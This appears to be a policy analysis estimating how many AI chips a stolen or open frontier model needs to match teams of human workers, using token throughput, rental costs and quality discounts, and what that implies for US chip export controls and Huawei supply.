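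In engineering, automated tests do much of the checking. Some attacks on computer systems need no separate test, because it is clear whether the intruder got in. A low success rate can then be good enough, because the attack can be repeated until it works. Kimi K3's attack on a simulated company network succeeded one time in ten. At that rate, ten more attempts would have a 65% chance of at least one success if they were independent. Against a real target, though, a failed attempt might alert the defenders and make later attempts less likely to succeed.

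An assessment is harder to check because the reviewer has to go back to the sources, and can't tell from the text alone whether a document was missed. The hour in the table might be enough to check a short summary of known reports. A judgement about another country's intentions could take far longer to check, and it may be months before anyone knows whether it was right.

In open-ended research, averaging obscures the results that matter most. A laboratory might reject 99 proposals and gain more from the hundredth than from a year of routine work, but the formula would count it as one accepted task. If a reliable score exists, as in *TasteVal*, a program can discard the failures and people need to read only the best result. Otherwise, an expert has to read all 100, so the number of available experts limits the node's useful output more than the number of chips does.

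## How few chips a workforce-equivalent needs

The number of chips a team needs is its size divided by the number of useful workers per node, rounded up to a whole node and multiplied by eight. The formula below also adds a spare node, because a model split across eight chips stops working when any one of them fails.

chips = 8 × (team size ÷ useful workers per node, rounded up, + 1)

The low, middle and high cases use the same node outputs as before. Each case also assumes a number of tokens per worker-day, taken from Epoch AI's range of 0.8 to 8 million, and a quality discount. The discounts of 0.31 and 0.84 are the earlier results for repaired assessments and well-specified engineering. The middle case uses values between the extremes. A fourth case applies the middle assumptions to Kimi K3, because the leading closed models may be at least as large.

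| Case | Output tokens per day | Tokens per worker-day | Discount | Useful workers per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: V4 Pro, eight H200s | 100 million | 8 million | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Middle: Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | 270 million | 2.5 million | 0.5 | 54 |
| High: Kimi K2.6, eight B300s | 770 million | 0.8 million | 0.84 | 810 |
| Large model: Kimi K3, eight B300s | 48 million | 2.5 million | 0.5 | 9.6 |

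These give the following numbers of chips, including the spare node.

| Team size | Low | Middle | High | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 16 | 24 |
| 100 | 216 | 24 | 16 | 96 |
| 1,000 | 2,080 | 160 | 24 | 848 |
| 10,000 | about 20,700 | about 1,500 | 112 | about 8,300 |

The last column is probably the best guide for a stolen copy of a leading closed model, and there a team of 100 needs about 100 chips. If a model of that size also needed 8 million tokens per worker-day and had the 0.31 discount, the same team would need 440 chips. One spare node is too few for a fleet of hundreds, but keeping 5% in reserve would barely change the totals.

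In the low case, the number of people limits output more than the number of chips does. The discount of 0.31 depends on people checking and repairing drafts, and gaining the work of 100 people with this method would take about 220 people. A small group would have too few people to use 216 chips this way.

### Why ten workers need a whole server

The smallest workable installation is one node, or two if the model's weights do not fit on one, as with Kimi K3 on B200s. Adding a spare node raises the minimum to two or three.

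In the middle case, ten workers would use less than a fifth of a node's output, or the work of about one and a half chips. But the model is too big to fit on so few. Each chip in the node holds part of the weights, and generating even one token takes all the chips. Kimi K3's file would nearly fill the usable memory of six B300s, leaving very little for the KV cache, so in practice the model needs all eight.

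Smaller models can run on fewer chips. Kimi K2.6 runs on four B200s, so half a server would be enough for ten workers. This saves little, though, because operators usually buy these chips in servers of eight. Most of the cost therefore comes with the first worker, and adding the next few dozen costs almost nothing until the server is full.

### Rent, power and pay

SemiAnalysis uses a cost model to price a B200 at $1.73 to $2.60 an hour, depending on the type of provider, or about $330 to $500 a day for an eight-chip node. Market rents are now several times higher. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour and the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November, or about $1,830 and $2,080 a day for eight chips.

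If an analyst costs an employer $150,000 a year, including benefits and overheads, that is about $680 for each of 220 working days. A B300 node at the November price costs as much per day as three such analysts, while a B200 node at SemiAnalysis' rates would cost less than one analyst. The table divides the November rent by the number of useful workers.

| Eight B300s | Useful worker-days per day | Rent per useful worker-day |
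|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, high case | 810 | about $3 |
| Kimi K2.6, middle case | 54 | $39 |
| Kimi K3, middle assumptions | 9.6 | $217 |
| Kimi K3, 8 million tokens and 0.31 discount | 1.9 | $1,120 |

The node is cheaper than the analyst in every row but the last. These figures are for a node with enough work to keep it busy around the clock. If the K3 node ran for only eight hours a day but its owners paid for all 24, each useful worker-day would cost about $650, and the saving would almost disappear.

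Electricity adds little to the cost. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, about as much as ten American homes. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that comes to $24 to $36 a day, which the rental price normally includes. In the middle case, the 187 servers for a team of 10,000 would draw about 2 to 3 megawatts before cooling.

### The same sizing on H20, H200 and Huawei chips

The debate over chip exports to China has mostly been about the H20 and the H200, rather than the B300, and about how many chips Huawei can make.

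Estimating the number of chips needed requires a daily output figure for each type of chip. For the H20, the only single-server result is Haimaker's 75 million tokens a day, measured under a light load, so the server's true capacity could be well above that. For the H200, the estimate uses the low case of 100 million tokens a day.

No comparable measurement exists for Huawei's Ascend 910C, so the figure here is a rough estimate. In 2025 the American think tank IFP estimated that, for inference (running a trained model), the H20 is 20% faster than the H100 and the 910C is about 60% as fast as the H100. A 910C would then be about half as fast as an H20, which suggests that eight 910Cs would handle 37 million tokens a day. The table uses the middle assumptions of 2.5 million tokens per worker-day and a discount of 0.5.

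| Eight-chip server | Memory | Output tokens per day | Useful workers | Chips for a team of 100, with spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910C | 1,024 GB | about 37 million | 7.5 | 120 |
| H20 | 768 GB | 75 million | 15 | 64 |
| H200 | 1,128 GB | 100 million | 20 | 48 |
| B300 | 2,304 GB | 270 million | 54 | 24 |

The comparison is approximate because the models differ between rows. The H20 result is for a model the size of DeepSeek R1, and V4 Pro's weights would not fit on eight H20s with 96 GB each. Kimi K3 is too large for any one of the first three servers. Going by memory alone, it would need two nodes of H200s or 910Cs, or three of H20s, though Nvidia's own H200 set-up uses four nodes.

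Older or weaker chips therefore raise the number needed for a team of 100 from 24 to between 48 and 120. They also use more power and space, but a single large room could still hold them.

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, would reduce the gap. According to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), it is due in early 2027 with 288 GB of memory and 9.6 TB/s of bandwidth, 2.4 times the bandwidth of the Ascend 950. Eight would have as much memory as eight B300s, so one server could hold K3. The chip's specified bandwidth is also slightly higher than the B200's, but its output would depend on Huawei's software.

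### The volumes in the export-control debate

Export-control debates involve hundreds of thousands of chips. In 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had orders for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion. That is about $12,300 per chip, or just under $100,000 for eight, which is less than the analyst above costs for a year. IFP estimated that China already had about a million H20s and argued that the orders probably broke an existing rule against supplying Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia disclosed shortly afterwards that the US government had reached the same view.

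Policy on the more powerful H200 has changed several times since. On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, began reviewing H200 sales to China case by case instead of refusing them by default. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that this limit would allow just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips they expected Chinese factories to make that year.

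Far fewer chips have reached the mainland. Washington approved ten buyers, and James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each could have up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong by early November because Beijing was withholding approval for large imports. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each.

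Huawei fills part of the shortfall. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports Huawei's figure of more than 1,000 "supernodes" of 910C chips in use. If each has 384 chips, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 design, that makes about 384,000 chips. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) notes that Huawei has admitted supply cannot keep up with demand.

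The next table converts these volumes into useful workers at the rates above.

| Chips | Number | Eight-chip servers | Useful workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s on order in 2025 | 1.3 million | 162,500 | 2.4 million |
| H200s that US policy might have allowed | about 1 million | 125,000 | 2.5 million |
| H200s in Hong Kong | 600,000 | 75,000 | 1.5 million |
| 910Cs in Huawei's supernodes | 384,000 | 48,000 | 360,000 |
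| H200s at one large Chinese company | 10,000 | 1,250 | 25,000 |

A team of 100 would use about 0.5% of the H200s at one of those companies, or 0.005% of the H20 order.

### Why a limit on quantity misses small uses

The argument that chip limits do little against small uses has four steps.

1. A limit on sales reduces the total number of chips in a country, and the total work those chips can do falls roughly in proportion.
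2. The limit prevents a particular use only if the people who want it can't get enough chips for it.
3. A team of 100 worker-equivalents needs tens of chips, or a few hundred under poor assumptions, while China has at least hundreds of thousands.
4. Even a very strict limit therefore leaves enough chips for many such teams. If China had only 1% of the million H20s in IFP's estimate, the remaining 10,000 could still supply about 150 teams of 100.

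The second step is the weakest, because scarce chips go to whoever has the most money or political priority. A government agency would probably be among the first to get them, but a criminal group might not. Scarcity also raises prices. If rents rose tenfold, a useful worker-day in the middle case would cost about $390, still less than the analyst's $680. With a model as large as K3, it would cost about $2,200, so the work would have to be worth much more than an ordinary analyst's to justify the expense.

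Threshold-based rules have the same gap. IFP calculated that a Chinese site could hold up to about 2,700 H20s without counting as a supercomputer. That many chips would fill 337 servers and, at the rate above, do the work of about 5,000 people.

In November 2026, BIS added a rule on remote access, which it said was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), added up across linked data centres. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied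 by the number of bits in each operation. A B200 performs 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 36,000 and the threshold equals about 330 B200s.

The rule's threshold is about 220 chips for the faster B300, or 27 full servers. Those servers could do the work of about 1,500 people in the middle case, or 260 with a model as large as K3. The rule is aimed at large-scale computing, and matching a team of 100 people would take fewer chips than the threshold in both cases.

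A threshold low enough to catch such a team would also affect many ordinary customers. Tang and Tran warn that low thresholds could mean more logging and identity checks for academic researchers, start-ups and other lawful users. A regulator that counted only chips would struggle to tell a university group with a few dozen chips from the team of 100.

Measures that apply to each chip or to the weights avoid this problem. IFP recommends giving manufacturers an incentive to build in location checks, which would show which country a chip is in. Such a check works equally well for 24 chips and 24,000. But Tang and Tran report that early versions are accurate only to within a few hundred miles, and a chip's location does not reveal what it is doing.

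Protecting the weights would prevent the problem, at least for closed models. The November rule removed the January 2025 export classification for model weights, but this probably makes little difference to theft, because thieves would ignore a licence requirement.

### Mass deployment

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, makes the strongest case for limits on quantity in the ChinaTalk interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. He argues that a country short of chips might serve one million users instead of ten million, which would bring in less data and less revenue to pay for the next model. He adds that a developer with ten times as much computing power as a competitor has, in effect, ten times as many AI employees.

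The numbers support this for anything that depends on scale. At Meta's estimated rate of use, a middle-case node can serve 270 people. Giving 100 million office workers the same amount would take about 370,000 nodes, or 3 million B300s. Every volume in the table is far below that, and all of those chips are slower than the B300. The shortage is also visible at China's largest sites. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

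A few hundred chips would not noticeably change a large economy. Even 10,000 extra workers would add only 0.01% to a workforce of 100 million. Some government functions employ far fewer people. By Fingar's figures, the American intelligence agencies had about 20,000 analysts in 2011, so 1,000 more would have been a 5% increase. Doing the work of those 1,000 analysts would take 160 chips in the middle case and 848 with a model as large as K3.

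AI research falls between these extremes. In METR's speedrun test, experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If chips divide the same way, a team of 100 that needs 24 chips for its agents would need 80 to 240 in total. That is still few chips, but it is enough only for small experiments. Heim estimated at the time of the interview that training a competitive model took around 20,000 chips, and he thought future models might need millions. Limits on the number of chips can therefore hold back a rival developer even if they don't stop it from running a stolen model.

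Heim's argument is compatible with the argument about small uses. Heim also describes stolen weights as a shortcut, because training may take tens of thousands of chips but produces a file.

### Software, engineers and data

A thief also needs software to run the model, engineers to maintain it and data for it to work on. Free serving software is good enough for the open models, but a closed model may have an unusual design that this software does not support, and a first attempt to run it could be very slow. AMD's own engineers achieved the hundredfold speed-up of DeepSeek V4 on the company's chips.

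| Speed compared with the middle case | Chips for a team of 100 |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 24 |
| One tenth | 160 |
| One hundredth | about 1,500 |

Poor software can undo most of the advantage of needing few chips. If it cut the speed to a hundredth of normal, the team would need more than a tenth of the H200s at one of the large Chinese internet companies. A government could obtain that many, but most smaller groups could not.

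Staff are a fixed cost. Ten engineers at $150,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, about twice the rent of a B300 node at November prices. Ten analysts would cost the same, so the engineers would use up the whole saving from ten worker-equivalents. With 1,000 worker-equivalents, the engineers would cost only 1% as much as the analysts.

The need for data depends on the job. An intelligence agency already has more documents than its staff can read, while a new group may have nothing worth analysing. This reply is therefore much stronger for small groups than for states, and it gives no reason to think that limiting the number of chips would constrain a state.

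### When open models are close behind

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty post, Banerjee argues that stealing a closed model may not be worth the trouble if open models are only a couple of months behind, because the frontier weights would have little extra value. A thief also couldn't make much money by selling public access, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs.

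Estimates of the lag range from about three to eight months, which is longer than Banerjee's couple of months but still short. After that time, a stolen model loses its lead over open models unless the thief steals a newer one. Theft would add almost nothing on tasks like the Rails programming test, where Kimi K3 nearly matched Fable 5.1, but it might help more with work like that of Epoch AI's staff, where open models did badly.

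Banerjee's argument is a reason to worry less about theft, but it also supports the view that limits on the number of chips miss small uses. If an open model is nearly as good as a stolen one, anyone with a suitable server can have much the same workforce without stealing anything. The table of chips per team applies to both open and stolen models.

Banerjee makes an exception for models that a developer uses internally but has not released, because the public lag does not apply to them. The post imagines a future GPT-8 that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging country could steal to catch up. Stolen weights are probably worth most in this case, but a few dozen chips are also least likely to be enough. The agents would produce ideas faster than so few chips could test them, so the thief would get much less than the fivefold gain.

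### Tasks that use more tokens

Models increasingly improve their answers by generating more reasoning. Heim gives the example of a response that takes ten seconds instead of one, which leaves the chips less available to other users during that time. If a worker-day needed ten times as many tokens, or 25 million, matching a team of 100 would take 160 chips in the middle case. With a hundred times as many tokens, it would take about 1,500.

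The team would exceed the TPP threshold of about 220 B300s if its token use rose roughly 14-fold. This is possible for difficult research, where an operator may run many attempts and keep the best, but less likely for routine work such as sorting documents.

Better chips and models, however, reduce the number of chips needed. Heim expects a given task to need less computing over time, so a job that once took 500 chip-hours might take only 100. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If that continued for four years, a threshold fixed in TPP would allow about ten times as much agent work.
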